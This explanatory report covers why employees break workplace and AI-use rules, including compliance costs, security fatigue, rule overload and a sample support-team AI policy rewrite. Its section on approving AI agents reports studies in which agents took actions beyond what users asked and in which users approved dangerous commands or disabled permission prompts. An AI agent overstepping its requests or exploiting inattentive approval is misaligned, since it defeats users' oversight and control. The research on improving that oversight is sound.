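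Hudson and colleagues cite better evidence that violations are dangerous, from a survey of 1,656 drivers. Drivers who reported more violations were more likely to have had accidents, even after the researchers allowed for age, gender and exposure to traffic. Reported errors and lapses did not predict accidents. The survey doesn't show that people break more rules over time. The computer simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift that Rasmussen described, which shows that his account is coherent but not that real workplaces behave that way.

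Employers could test for drift more directly using records of AI use. If drift occurs, compliance with a new rule should fall in the months after its introduction, and new employees' compliance should gradually move toward that of the team they join. An employer would have to account for other changes over the same period, such as better tools or heavier workloads.

The drift account also assumes that people once followed the rule. Many AI users never did, because their habits were already routine when their employer introduced the policy. In those teams, the employer is trying to end an established practice, and going back to how people worked before the deadline pressure began would not help.

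Some violations are sensible responses to bad rules. The reason Mascini encountered most often was that a rule was "impossible", by which workers meant too general, far-fetched or counterproductive in the situation. A repairman explained that it took him half an hour to fetch a form and equipment for a three-minute weld, even though there was already a fire hose on the spot. Mascini also cites a study of power-line electricians who did not wear some protective equipment because it blocked their view and slowed them down in an emergency.

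Following a rule can be fatal. When the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha caught fire in 1988, many workers went to the accommodation block to await instructions, as they had been trained to do. Hudson and colleagues report that most of those who complied died, and that the survivors were people who disobeyed and jumped.

An AI rule can be pointless when it covers harmless uses. If employees need legal approval for every use of a chatbot, someone who has one reformat a public train timetable without asking breaks the rule but puts nothing at risk. If the employer counts this as a violation, it is stronger evidence of a problem with the rule than with the employee.

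Workers can also be wrong about which rules are pointless. Mascini acknowledges that people who face a risk every day may stop noticing it. A payroll clerk may feel sure that removing the names makes a salary sheet anonymous, even though the job titles still identify half the staff.

An employer cannot tell from a violation count alone whether the rule or the habit needs to change. Hudson and colleagues recommend asking workers what they expect to have to do, rather than what they intend to do. If they expect to break a rule, the employer should ask why, and why nobody has fixed the problem. Managers can ask these questions about an AI rule before it takes effect, when an analyst can still say that she has no time for a required check without admitting that she skips it.

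## The cost of compliance and security fatigue

When an analyst says she has no time for a required check, she means that it takes more than she can spare. The cost of compliance includes the time and effort a rule takes, the work it interrupts and any embarrassment it causes, such as having to tell a client that a chatbot wrote the draft. Each of these may be trivial on any one occasion. Research on computer security offers the best evidence of what people do when such small burdens keep recurring, because employees have lived with passwords, encryption and access controls for decades.

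### The compliance budget

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) reports interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. Their decisions depended mainly on the costs and benefits they personally experienced or expected. Beautement and colleagues argue that workers will bear only a limited cost for their employer, which they call the compliance budget, and that compliance falls once workers reach that limit.

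If workers have a limited compliance budget, rules that seem unrelated can affect one another. A payroll clerk who has used up her patience on three log-ins may paste the salary sheet into a chatbot with the names still in it, although removing them would take only a few minutes. Beautement and colleagues therefore advise employers to use the budget where compliance matters most.

Seventeen people can explain their own reasons, but they are too few to show how common those reasons are. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *“Comply or Die” Is Dead*, had 126 interviews from the American and British parts of a large energy company and a survey of 1,256 employees, though they analysed only a subset of the interviews. The company had publicly promised that nobody would suffer for speaking honestly, and most of the people interviewed admitted to breaking security rules.

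Half had shared passwords to let colleagues without the right permissions into a system, because changing the permissions "would take ages". 53% had put data they considered sensitive on their own unencrypted USB drives, which were quicker to use than the company's encrypted ones. Some of these violations were favours to colleagues, as they were among the remote workers Posey and Shoss surveyed.

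Employees also broke rules for reasons other than the burden of complying. Some misjudged the risk, for instance by believing that files deleted from a drive could not be recovered. Others could not comply because the encrypted drives were too small for their files. Similarly, even willing workers cannot use an approved chatbot for a forty-page contract if it rejects the document.

One survey question described a group working to a deadline that must share a large archive of restricted files, but some members lack permission to open them, and arranging access takes about a week. The most popular response, at 32.6%, was to email the archive to everyone on the group's mailing list. The people who chose it rated its severity 4 out of 5, so they knew it was a serious breach. In written comments, most respondents described the consequences of missing the deadline as definite and severe, and the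 security risk as only potential.

All four responses on offer broke the rules, so the 32.6% is not a violation rate. People choosing at random would have picked each response 25% of the time. The severity rating is more informative because it suggests that a reminder of the risk would have changed little. A recruiter waiting for the legal department to approve an AI tool faces much the same choice.

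### Weighing minutes against consequences

These findings suggest a simple rule for predicting what a worker will do. She complies when

p × S + B > t × v

- p is the chance, as she sees it, that breaking the rule will bring a penalty.
- S is how bad that penalty would be for her, expressed in money. Multiplying p by S gives the expected penalty that she avoids by complying.
- B is any personal benefit of complying, such as catching a mistake before a client does.
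- t is the number of minutes that the rule takes.
- v is what one minute is worth to her at that moment.

Suppose an analyst must spend 15 minutes checking an AI summary. She thinks that skipping the check carries a 1 in 200 chance of a reprimand, which she would pay £1,000 to avoid, so the expected penalty is £5. Catching her own mistakes is worth another £4 to her. She values a minute of her time at 50p on a quiet afternoon and at £2 just before a deadline.

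| | Quiet afternoon | Before a deadline | Before a deadline, with a four-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty avoided | £5 | £5 | £5 |
| Personal benefit | £4 | £4 | £4 |
| Cost of the time | £7.50 | £30 | £8 |
| Prediction | Checks | Skips the check | Checks |

The deadline makes each minute more valuable, because the last fifteen minutes may decide whether the summary reaches the client on time. The penalty and the length of the check stay the same. To make the full check worthwhile again through penalties alone, the employer would have to raise the chance of a reprimand above 2.6%, more than five times what it was. Cutting the check to four minutes also works, if the shorter check still catches the worker's mistakes.

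People don't calculate the costs and benefits of following a rule while they work, and few could put a price on a reprimand. *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson, 2018) tested whether they still behave roughly as if they did. Participants managed a simulated online bank account and decided whether to protect it with two-factor authentication, which adds a step at log-in. The researchers told them the risk of losing the account and calculated the cost of the extra step from the time it took and an estimate of each participant's wage.

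More than half of the participants made the choice that served them best. This is weak support, since random choices between two options would be right about half the time. The stronger support is that people chose well more often when the risk was higher. Past behaviour, knowledge of the costs and, to a lesser extent, awareness of the risks together explained 61% of the variation in decisions. The decision rule leaves out past behaviour, but the influence of past behaviour fits the evidence on habit.

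The participants also knew the odds, whereas an analyst knows from experience how long a check takes but can only guess how likely anyone is to notice if she skips it.

### Experiments on effort

Several experiments varied the effort needed to follow a safety instruction and recorded whether people complied. *Warning compliance* (McKenna, 1988), an undergraduate thesis that Wogalter supervised, used a mask-and-gloves task like the one in Wogalter's later experiments on time pressure. Fewer people complied when doing so took more effort. People were also more likely to comply if they saw somebody else do so, and less likely if they saw somebody ignore the warning, whether the effort was large or small. Wogalter, Allison and McKenna published research on the same two influences in 1989.

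Their work also covered a sign on a door warning that it was broken and could injure people. The sign had almost no effect unless another door stood within several feet. At racquetball courts, Dingus and colleagues found that signs about eye injuries led more players to wear goggles only when the goggles were right beside the courts.

If players won't walk a short distance for goggles to protect their own eyes, a sales assistant may not open a second program to protect a customer's address. The experiments support the decision rule's premise that compliance falls as effort rises. But fetching goggles is a single physical act, while checking a summary takes judgement and concentration. No experiment described here measures how much compliance falls with each extra minute of that kind of work.

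### When a rule costs more than it saves

A short step can take up much of a worker's time if it is repeated often. Suppose an employer requires staff to run every document through software that removes personal details before they give it to a chatbot. The step takes four minutes, and a worker does it 12 times a day. That is 48 minutes, or a tenth of an eight-hour day. A manager who tries the step once before approving the rule spends only four minutes on it and may not notice how much time it takes over a day.

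Repetition can also make later steps more costly than earlier ones. If each step takes four minutes and the worker's time is worth 50p a minute, a step costs her £2, so she will comply if doing so is worth £2.50 to her. By late afternoon, the steps have taken more than half an hour, and she has less time left for the rest of her work. Once a minute is worth more than about 62p, she will start to skip the step. To an observer, she would seem to have run out of compliance budget, although only the value of her time had changed.

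Limiting the rule to the three documents a day that contain personal details would cut the time spent complying to 12 minutes. Faster software that took one minute per document would also cut it to 12 minutes.

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that internet users who ignore security advice are often behaving rationally, because the effort of following it would outweigh the harm from the attacks. Everyone has to make that effort every day, while only the few who would have become victims benefit.

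In one of his examples, an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours recovering. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, or just under one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that each day to follow wastes more time than the attack, even if it prevents every case.

Herley then used an estimate that phishing (tricking people into giving their passwords to a fake site) caught 0.37% of users a year. If each victim lost 10 hours, the average loss across all users was 2.2 minutes a year. Inspecting web addresses for one minute a day would have taken each user 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long. Banks usually refunded stolen money, so users had little else to gain from the effort.

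He accepts that security advice has some value, since strong passwords are better than weak ones, but argues that the people who give it don't count the time users spend following it. Each instruction may look reasonable alone, but together they demand more effort than anyone has. A user with no effort to spare can take on a new precaution only by dropping an old one, which is close to what Beautement and colleagues mean by a budget.

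Herley's home internet users spend their own time to prevent their own losses, whereas an employer pays for its workers' time and suffers most of the harm when they break a rule. If 100 workers each lose 48 minutes a day to a security rule for 220 days, the employer loses 17,600 hours a year, worth £528,000 at £30 an hour. If the rule removes a 1 in 10 annual chance of a leak that would cost £10 million, it prevents an expected loss of £1 million a year and is worth having, although each worker would still be better off skipping it. If the leak would cost only £1 million, the expected saving is £100,000, and workers who break the rule save their employer money.

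Herley's method is hard to apply because reliable figures for harm are scarce. He complained that nobody knew how many accounts criminals had broken into because of weak passwords, and employers know even less about how often text entered into a public chatbot leads to a loss. The method is also more convincing for frequent, modest harms than for a rare disaster, because a small error in the estimated chance of a £10 million leak can reverse the conclusion. His argument therefore supports questioning rules that cover harmless uses of AI, such as formatting a public timetable, but not dropping a rule against pasting in a customer database.

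### Weariness with repeated demands

The decision rule assumes that a worker still makes a decision each time. People with security fatigue, a weariness with repeated security demands, may instead ignore the demands or take the easiest option without considering what is at stake.

The term "security fatigue" became widely known in 2016 through a study by Stanton, Theofanos and colleagues, most of them at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They interviewed 40 computer users about their online activities and understanding of security. More than half alluded to fatigue without being asked about it. In a NIST blog post quoted by CyberScoop, Theofanos said people who once had one work password now had to remember 25 or 30. The researchers concluded that fatigue brings "a sense of resignation and a loss of control", according to the Internet Society's *'Security Fatigue'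 Complicates the Battle Against Data Breaches*.

Some people had also persuaded themselves that they had nothing worth protecting. Dark Reading's *Decision-making overload with passwords, certificates, software updates frustrates users* reports that one person told the researchers thieves were welcome to a blueberry muffin recipe. A tired payroll clerk might similarly tell herself that everyone's salary is already online.

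The interviewers did not ask about fatigue, which is a strength because they did not prompt people to complain of it. But the interviews can't show that fatigue caused anyone to break a rule, since someone who has always ignored security advice may find it a respectable explanation. eWeek's *How 'Security Fatigue' Affects Our Choices Online* (2016) reports that the interviews took place between January and March 2011 in the Washington area and central Pennsylvania, so the evidence is older than the publication date suggests.

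NIST's researchers recommended giving people fewer security decisions, making the right action simple and keeping decisions consistent across situations. An employer could make decisions more consistent by applying the same data rule to every chatbot, so that staff don't have to remember which ones they can give a client's name to.

### What repetition does to attention

People can stop noticing a warning without feeling tired of it. Psychologists call this habituation, a weaker response to something repeated. In 2018, Vance and colleagues reported a study that used brain scans and eye tracking to measure it over a five-day working week. Attention to security warnings fell as people saw the same ones repeatedly and recovered only partly between days.

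The same researchers ran a three-week field experiment with the permission warnings people see when they install apps on their phones. Participants heeded the warnings substantially less as the weeks went by, but the decline was smaller among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Since the different designs take about the same effort to read, that difference is evidence of habituation rather than of a change in effort.

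Experience can also teach people that a warning is usually wrong. Herley looked at browser warnings about certificates, the files websites use to prove their identity, and found no evidence that one had ever saved anyone from harm. Nearly all the warnings came from legitimate sites with expired or faulty certificates. Anyone who learned to click past them in 2009 was being sensible, though the habit would not have helped them when a warning was real.

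Hospital software produces a similar pattern. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to on-screen reminders about their patients' care. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by about 30% with each additional reminder during the same visit, and by about 10% for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats.

These were records of ordinary practice, so other things may have contributed to the decline. A patient with several illnesses sets off more reminders and leaves the doctor less time for each. A doctor may also reject a repeated reminder because she had a good reason to refuse it last month. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show how much of the decline comes from lost attention and how much from sound judgement.

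### Approving what an AI agent does

Many employers rely on similar prompts to control AI agents. The agent waits for the user to click to approve an action before it deletes a file or runs a command. In effect, users must follow a checking rule dozens or hundreds of times a day. A developer who receives 200 prompts and reads each for 15 seconds spends 50 minutes reading them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

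A high approval rate alone does not prove that people have stopped reading. If 3 in every 100 commands deserve refusal, a perfectly careful user and one who refuses 3% at random will both approve 97%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they look harder at plans than at commands. But a user may reject a plan because she wants the work done differently, and she has no such reason to reject a routine command to list files.

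To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, partway through each coding session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation or fatigue, but it could also reflect which testers reached the fiftieth prompt. Those who click without reading get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented at that point. Repetition within the session cannot explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. Some may have already had the habit of clicking "approve" from years of using other software.

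The laboratory setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people careful, but they weren't working on their own code and had little to lose from a bad command. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it used the study to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

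Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found people much more selective. The study's 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and other everyday tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action let through 96 of 238 such oversteps, or 40%.

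Refusal was probably easier in Yan's experiment because the prompts described each action in ordinary language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third concerned something the user had not requested. A developer may see hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one. People who rarely need to refuse get little practice at it and little benefit from reading the prompts.

The wording of prompts seems to be a serious problem in commercial products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most of these products show a bare command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt had not made clear what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup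 script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains, so even a user who reads the prompt carefully learns little about what they are approving.

Another 80 reports, some overlapping with the 31, involved users who had turned approval off. They accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. These reports are collected complaints, so they cannot show how often turning approval off leads to harm, but the practice is common. According to Anthropic's figures, 62% of Claude Code users had used a mode without permission prompts or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

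Developers say that time pressure affects how closely they scrutinize an agent's actions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Scrutiny also varied with their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. The researchers warn designers against assuming that repeated approvals reflect a stable preference, because a person may click "approve" out of fatigue. An agent that learned from such clicks would stop requesting approval for actions its user had been too tired to read.

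The number of recorded approvals is therefore poor evidence that anyone supervised an agent. Planting an occasional false prompt, as Anthropic did, would provide better evidence. Approval works best for the few actions that are hard to undo, with a plain description of what each will change. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

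### Is there really a budget?

Nobody has measured a compliance budget. The idea comes from interviews with employees, and an employee who finds each of ten rules slightly too much effort would describe much the same experience as one who has enough patience for only five of them.

Hielscher, Friedauer and colleagues, in *Case Study*, tried to measure the whole burden of security at one site of a German car-parts supplier because, they note, researchers usually study a single security measure at a time. Their 2022 survey drew 182 valid responses, and 65 employees named 125 sources of disruption, most often passwords and other log-in procedures. The researchers include lost concentration, frustration and stress in the burden as well as lost time, so counting only minutes will understate the burden of a rule. The survey used too many different scales for a full statistical analysis, and it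 did not identify a threshold at which people stop complying.

If the demands on workers draw on one shared budget rather than separate ones, relieving workers of one demand should make them more careful about the others. Yan's experiment offers a rough test, because another group of participants could set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could allow the action, forbid it or have the agent ask first. This option cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of the agent's oversteps that the group blocked was 20 percentage points lower. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 oversteps that went through.

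That result counts against the simplest version of the budget idea, in which people who face fewer demands take more care with each one, but it doesn't refute the idea. Eighteen prompts may be too few to exhaust anybody, and the two groups differed in more than the number of prompts. Participants may have felt safe enough to relax because they had written their own rules.

A compliance budget, meaning how much a worker is willing to give the employer, could explain why hand cleaning falls over a hospital shift, but tiredness could explain it equally well. Because the budget is a limit on willingness and not a store of mental energy, the failed attempts to reproduce the depletion of self-control are little evidence for or against it.

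A better test would remove a time-consuming security step for randomly chosen teams and record whether they followed the unchanged AI rules more often. If they did, an employer could improve compliance with its data rule by making log-ins quicker. If they did not, compliance with each rule would depend on the time and effort that rule itself requires.

The time it takes to follow a rule matters in either case, and an employer can measure it by timing several people during real work, preferably on a day with a deadline. It can then multiply the result by the number of times the rule applies. The person who wrote the rule should not be timed, because she already knows what it means and where to click.

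## The number, length and wording of rules

To follow a rule, a worker has to find it, read it and decide whether it applies to what she is doing. An employer can reduce that work by making its rules simpler, which can mean having fewer rules, shortening the text, or drawing clear lines that people can apply without judgement.

A short policy can be harder to apply than a long one. "Use AI responsibly" is a single three-word rule, but it doesn't help a payroll clerk decide whether she may paste salaries without names into an AI tool. A table that marks 60 kinds of document as allowed or not allowed is long, but the clerk only has to find the right row.

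Each kind of simplicity saves a different part of t, the number of minutes that following a rule takes:

t = f + r + j + d

- f is the time spent finding the rules that bear on the task.
- r is the time spent reading them.
- j is the time spent judging whether and how they apply.
- d is the time spent doing what they require.

Having fewer rules mainly cuts the time workers spend finding the right one (f), a shorter text cuts reading time (r), and a clear line cuts the time spent judging a case (j). None of these changes cuts the time it takes to do what a rule requires (d). If an analyst needs 15 minutes to compare an AI summary with a contract, she will still need 15 minutes after her employer shortens the policy from ten pages to one. Also, once a worker knows the rules, finding and reading them takes almost no time until somebody changes them.

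### Too many rules

The best-documented case of too many rules comes from hospitals. For *Breaking the rules* (2011), Carthey, Walker and colleagues counted the policies and guidelines on the intranets of three hospital trusts in central London and found between 192 and 457 at each. They estimated that 75 covered the care of one elderly patient having emergency surgery for a broken hip. A head of anaesthetics who wanted to pass on all the relevant guidance would have had to search the publications of 21 organisations.

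Some of the policies covered things like how to answer a telephone or whether staff could wear Crocs in operating theatres. Carthey and colleagues argue that trivial policies make staff less willing to follow important ones, much as the idea of a compliance budget would predict.

Their count shows how many rules the staff had, but not how often the staff followed them. They cite two papers from 1998 for the claim that people comply less as the number of prescriptive rules grows. One of these, Lawton's study of railway shunters, examined why people broke rules, not whether they broke more when they had more of them.

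Hale, Borys and Adams (2011), in *Regulatory Overload*, a working paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, cite studies in which the sheer volume of rules made them less effective in the nuclear and railway industries. But they found few measurements of how the volume of safety, health and environmental regulation affects companies. Too many AI rules plausibly reduce compliance, but the evidence is thin even in the industries where researchers have studied the problem longest.

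Workers are less likely to follow every rule when there are many, even if nobody feels overloaded. Suppose a worker follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others. She will follow all the rules 81% of the time if there are four, but only 54% of the time if there are twelve.

Safety researchers have also studied how unnecessary rules pile up. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, in *Safety clutter* (2026), trace the idea to a 2018 paper by Rae and colleagues, who defined clutter as safety procedures, documents, roles and activities that accumulate without making the work safer. Rae and colleagues described three ways in which it builds up, and each has a likely counterpart in AI rules:

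- Duplication means several activities that serve the same purpose. A recruiter describes her AI tool on a form for the legal department and again on a form for IT.
- Generalisation means applying a rule to people it doesn't fit. An employer makes its sales staff take the security steps that it designed for software developers.
- Over-specification means adding so much detail that a simple precaution becomes paperwork. An analyst who has checked the dates in a summary must also fill in two pages about how she checked them.

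Rae and colleagues also found that organisations add safety tasks more easily than they remove them. Accidents often prompt new tasks, but few events prompt a review of old ones. Hale and colleagues point to a similar incentive among regulators, who are more likely to be blamed for failing to prevent a new problem than for controlling an old one too tightly. A compliance manager is in much the same position, since she will probably add a clause to the AI policy after a source code leak but is unlikely to be thanked for deleting one.

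Deleting rules has its own risks. Raheemy and colleagues held three focus groups with construction safety practitioners and observed work on 11 building sites. Of the four families of clutter they identified, three consist of useful activities that had become excessive, irrelevant to the job or hard for workers to access, and one consists of activities with little value in themselves. They warn that cutting too broadly may remove real protection, and they accept that clutter has not yet been shown to cause serious injuries. An employer with a bloated AI policy should therefore look for the useful part of each clause before deleting it.

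### Long documents and changing versions

Carthey and colleagues found one medicines policy that ran to 122 pages. Operating theatre staff said they could "never find the controlled drugs section". The length was a problem because they had to search the whole policy for the one part they needed.

Shortening a text can make it harder to apply. If an employer replaces a list of 15 kinds of forbidden data with the words "sensitive data", each worker saves a minute of reading. But if she then spends half a minute on each task wondering whether, for example, an order number is sensitive, she has lost that minute by the end of her second task. Cutting background, definitions and repetition doesn't have this drawback.

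Frequent changes can undo the benefit of a short text, because workers have to find and read the rules again. They may also follow an old version. Carthey and colleagues cite the inquiry into the death of a patient who had been injected in the spine with the cancer drug vincristine. The inquiry found that the ward had two versions of its haematology guidelines. The protocol also referred to a more detailed protocol without giving its name or location.

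AI rules may change unusually often. For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025), Díaz, Shelby and colleagues held focus groups with 30 American technology workers in October and November 2023. One policy analyst, who had worked on internal policies for generative AI, described rewriting processes "almost weekly". An engineer said that guidelines written for one version of a model might not apply to the next. The analyst's account is one person's experience from the first year after ChatGPT's release, and employers may now rewrite their rules more or less often. Still, it suggests keeping anything that changes quickly, such as model names, out of the rules that people have to remember. A rule like "Use the AI button in the help desk" still applies when the company changes the model behind the button.

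D'Arcy, Herath and Shoss (2014), in *Understanding Employee Responses to Stressful Information Security Requirements*, surveyed 539 employees about stress from computer security requirements that were too many, too complex or uncertain because they kept changing. Employees under more of this stress were more likely to justify violations to themselves, which psychologists call moral disengagement, and those who did so were more likely to commit them.

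In an interview for University of Delaware's *Security overload may cause employee cyber-stress*, D'Arcy said that people who share a password may justify it by telling themselves that it is not as bad as stealing company information, or by blaming the employer for an unreasonable policy. A payroll clerk who pastes the salary sheet into an AI tool could likewise call the data policy unreasonable if nobody in her office has managed to follow it.

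D'Arcy, Herath and colleagues (2018), in *Employee Moral Disengagement in Response to Stressful Information Security Requirements*, found the same pattern among 150 employees of one Canadian academic institution. The original result is therefore less likely to be a fluke, but the new survey measured intentions to break rules, not actual violations. Neither survey can establish whether people saw the rules as excessive before or after they started breaking them, and people who already break security rules have a motive to call those rules excessive.

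D'Arcy recommends precise policies without jargon. The advice is sensible, but neither survey tested it by giving some employees a clearer policy than others. The researchers also combined overload, complexity and uncertainty into one measure of stress, so an employer cannot tell from the results whether to remove rules, reword them or stop changing them.

Lee (2024), in *Stress implications of compliance with information security policies*, identified overload and invasion of privacy as the two main sources of stress. Overload mattered more where security depended on policies and procedures than where it depended on technical measures such as encryption. Most AI usage rules are policies or procedures. But Lee measured stress, and stressed employees may still comply.

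### Clear lines and judgement

Employers also have to decide how much to leave to the worker's judgment. The rule "Never enter a customer's name in a chatbot" states exactly what is forbidden. "Do not enter anything that could harm a customer if it became public" is what lawyers call a standard, which sets an aim and leaves people to work out what it requires.

Safety researchers disagree about the number, length and wording of rules because they disagree about what rules are for. In *Working to rule, or working safely?*, Hale and Borys (2013) reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found two opposing views. In the first, experts at the top of an organisation set fixed, comprehensive limits on what workers may do, and managers should suppress violations. In the second, rules are local and changeable, workers are the experts, and much of their skill lies in adapting rules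 to varied real situations.

A head of IT might forbid all customer data in chatbots because she knows where the data goes and what damage a leak could do. A support agent might still paste in an order number because she knows from her work that it means nothing outside the company. She is right about the order number, but she may be wrong about what the chatbot supplier does with the rest of the message.

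*Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes a double bind for workers. They may stick to a procedure when the situation requires a change, as the workers who waited for instructions on Piper Alpha did, or they may adapt it and fail. In either case, an investigator can later say they should have done the opposite. A standard puts AI users in this position every time they apply it, whereas with a clear line they at least know what their employer will accept.

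How much judgement people can exercise depends on their time and expertise. Hale and colleagues report that large companies tend to prefer regulations that set goals, because they have specialists to interpret them, while small businesses often prefer concrete instructions. The comparison concerns companies, not employees, but a support agent with a queue of customers resembles the small business because she has nobody to interpret "appropriate use" for her before the next email.

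An example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. A support team wants AI help with 100 customer messages a week, which would save three minutes on each. Ten of them contain information that should not leave the company.

If a clear rule bans entering any customer message into the AI, the team gives up all of the AI's help and loses 300 minutes. If a standard leaves the decision to the agents, they spend half a minute judging each message. In a quiet week they recognise nine of the ten harmful messages and handle those without AI, but in a busy week they recognise only six. They never mistake a harmless message for a harmful one.

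| | Minutes lost in a week | Harmful messages entered |
|---|---|---|
| Clear line, always followed | 300 | 0 |
| Clear line, broken one time in five | 240 | 2 |
| Standard, quiet week | 77 | 1 |
| Standard, busy week | 68 | 4 |

If everybody follows the clear line, it takes 223 minutes more than the standard in a quiet week and prevents one harmful entry. It is worth having if that entry would do more damage than 223 minutes of work could make up for. In a busy week, it takes 58 extra minutes for each harmful entry prevented. Time pressure therefore strengthens the case for a clear line, provided that people still follow it.

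Agents may not follow the line, because 90 of the 100 messages it keeps out of the chatbot are harmless. If they break it one time in five without looking at what they paste, it performs worse on both time and leaks than the standard does in a quiet week. A clear line that forbids a lot of useful, harmless work can therefore lose its main advantage, certainty. A narrower line, such as one against pasting card numbers and passwords, would forbid less but could let other harmful details through.

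Hale and Borys propose managing rules by drawing on both views, with people continually monitoring how the rules work and adapting them. An employer could set a firm rule on customer data, have support agents report the harmless messages it blocks, and revise the rule each quarter. The agents' knowledge would improve the rule without each of them having to reinterpret it under a deadline.

Precise wording suits some AI rules better than others. An employer can list the permitted tools and require a disclosure line on every report. Rules for checking a chatbot's output are harder to define, because no instruction can list every way a chatbot may be wrong. "Compare every price and date with the order" is easier to follow than "review for accuracy", but a worker who checks only prices and dates could miss an invented delivery option.

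### Studies of AI policies

Researchers have only begun to examine how the form of an AI policy affects workers. In about early 2024, Nirschl, Glas and colleagues surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work (*Chat First, Worry Later*, 2026). Of these, 103 said their employer had a policy on generative AI. The most common requirements were to anonymise data (47 people), to leave out personal information (43) and to enter only documents below a certain level of confidentiality (41).

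The participants judged 11 statements about how ChatGPT handles data and averaged 36% correct, with "unsure" counted as wrong. Nine in ten wrongly believed the privacy policy guaranteed that personal information would be anonymised. People whose employer had a policy knew somewhat more but still averaged under 40%. They also used ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks. Rules about who may use such tools did not clearly differ from rules about how to use them in their effect on how often people used ChatGPT or for how many purposes. Nirschl and colleagues suggest that having a policy matters more than what is in it.

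That conclusion goes further than the data allow. The survey measured knowledge and use, not whether anyone followed the rules. Only 103 people had a policy, and many of them reported rules of several types. A comparison that small could easily miss a real difference. Nirschl and colleagues also acknowledge that employers with a policy may already have been more alert to privacy. An employer can reasonably infer that a policy need not discourage people from using AI, but not that every policy is adequate.

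The content of a rule ought to matter if jobs carry different risks, and some evidence suggests that workers in different jobs notice different risks. In Díaz and colleagues' focus groups, policy staff made 27 of the 35 remarks about abuse and fraud. Communications and content staff talked most about factual errors and invented information. These counts measure what people chose to discuss, not how often each problem occurs. Still, if only the legal department writes a policy, it will probably miss errors that content writers see every day.

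Only 21% of workers in a survey by the career platform Resume Now reported clear AI guidelines for their role, according to HRD, and 41% said their employer had given them no AI tools, training or guidance. The published figures don't show whether the 21% broke fewer rules than everyone else. The argument for role-specific guidance is that it saves time, since a support agent can skip clauses about source code and doesn't have to work out what "confidential" means for an order number.

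### Twelve clauses rewritten as four rules

The policy below and its rewrite are an illustration. They come from no real employer, and nobody has tested them. An online shop has eight support agents, who each answer 60 emails a day about orders and refunds. Their help-desk software includes an AI assistant that drafts replies. The company's general AI policy has twelve clauses:

1. Use only AI tools on the approved list.
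2. Complete the AI training before using any tool.
3. Anonymise personal data before entering it.
4. Do not enter documents classified as confidential.
5. Do not enter source code, passwords or security details.
6. Do not enter other companies' material without their permission.
7. Review all output for accuracy, bias and tone.
8. Tell recipients when AI has made a material contribution.
9. Get a manager's approval before sending AI-generated content outside the company.
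10. Get legal approval before using AI in decisions about individuals.
11. Keep a record of prompts and outputs.
12. Report any suspected breach to the security team within 24 hours.

Each clause makes sense for somebody in the company, but together they don't work for the support team. If the agents use AI for every reply, clause 9 requires their manager to approve 480 emails a day, which would take eight hours at a minute each. Clause 8 makes each agent decide 60 times a day whether the assistant's contribution was "material". The rewrite gives the team four rules:

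1. For customer emails, use only the AI button in the help desk.
2. Before you press it, delete card numbers, passwords and anything about a customer's health.
3. Before you send a reply, check every price, date and promise against the order page.
4. Never let AI decide whether to refuse a refund or close an account.

The employer takes over three of the old duties. It switches the button on only for agents who have done the training, adds a line about AI to every email, and has the software save each draft. Agents don't have to decide which emails need the line, but it will also appear on emails they wrote without AI.

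The team loses some protection. Rule 2 lists only three kinds of data, so agents can paste into the assistant a customer's remark that she is hiding from a violent former partner, along with her address. That may be acceptable if the supplier's contract protects the data, but the agents no longer have to think about it. They can also paste in an unreleased price list or a supplier's confidential manual, which clauses 4 and 6 covered. Rule 3 covers only facts, so an accurate but insulting reply passes the check, and no second person reads the emails before they go out.

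The rewrite also omits the duty to report a breach. This omission is the hardest to defend, because the duty takes no time on days when nothing goes wrong. A fifth rule, "If you paste in something you shouldn't have, tell your team leader straight away", would probably be worth the extra line.

The employer must also decide what happens to the twelve clauses. If they still apply to the support team, agents have sixteen rules to follow, and a manager could discipline an agent under a clause the agent reasonably thought the short version had replaced. Carthey and colleagues found that having several policies on one topic left hospital staff unsure which to follow. If the clauses no longer apply, no rule covers agents who use AI for anything other than customer emails, such as using a public chatbot to write up the team's complaint figures. One solution is a single default rule that agents must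 ask their team leader before any such use.

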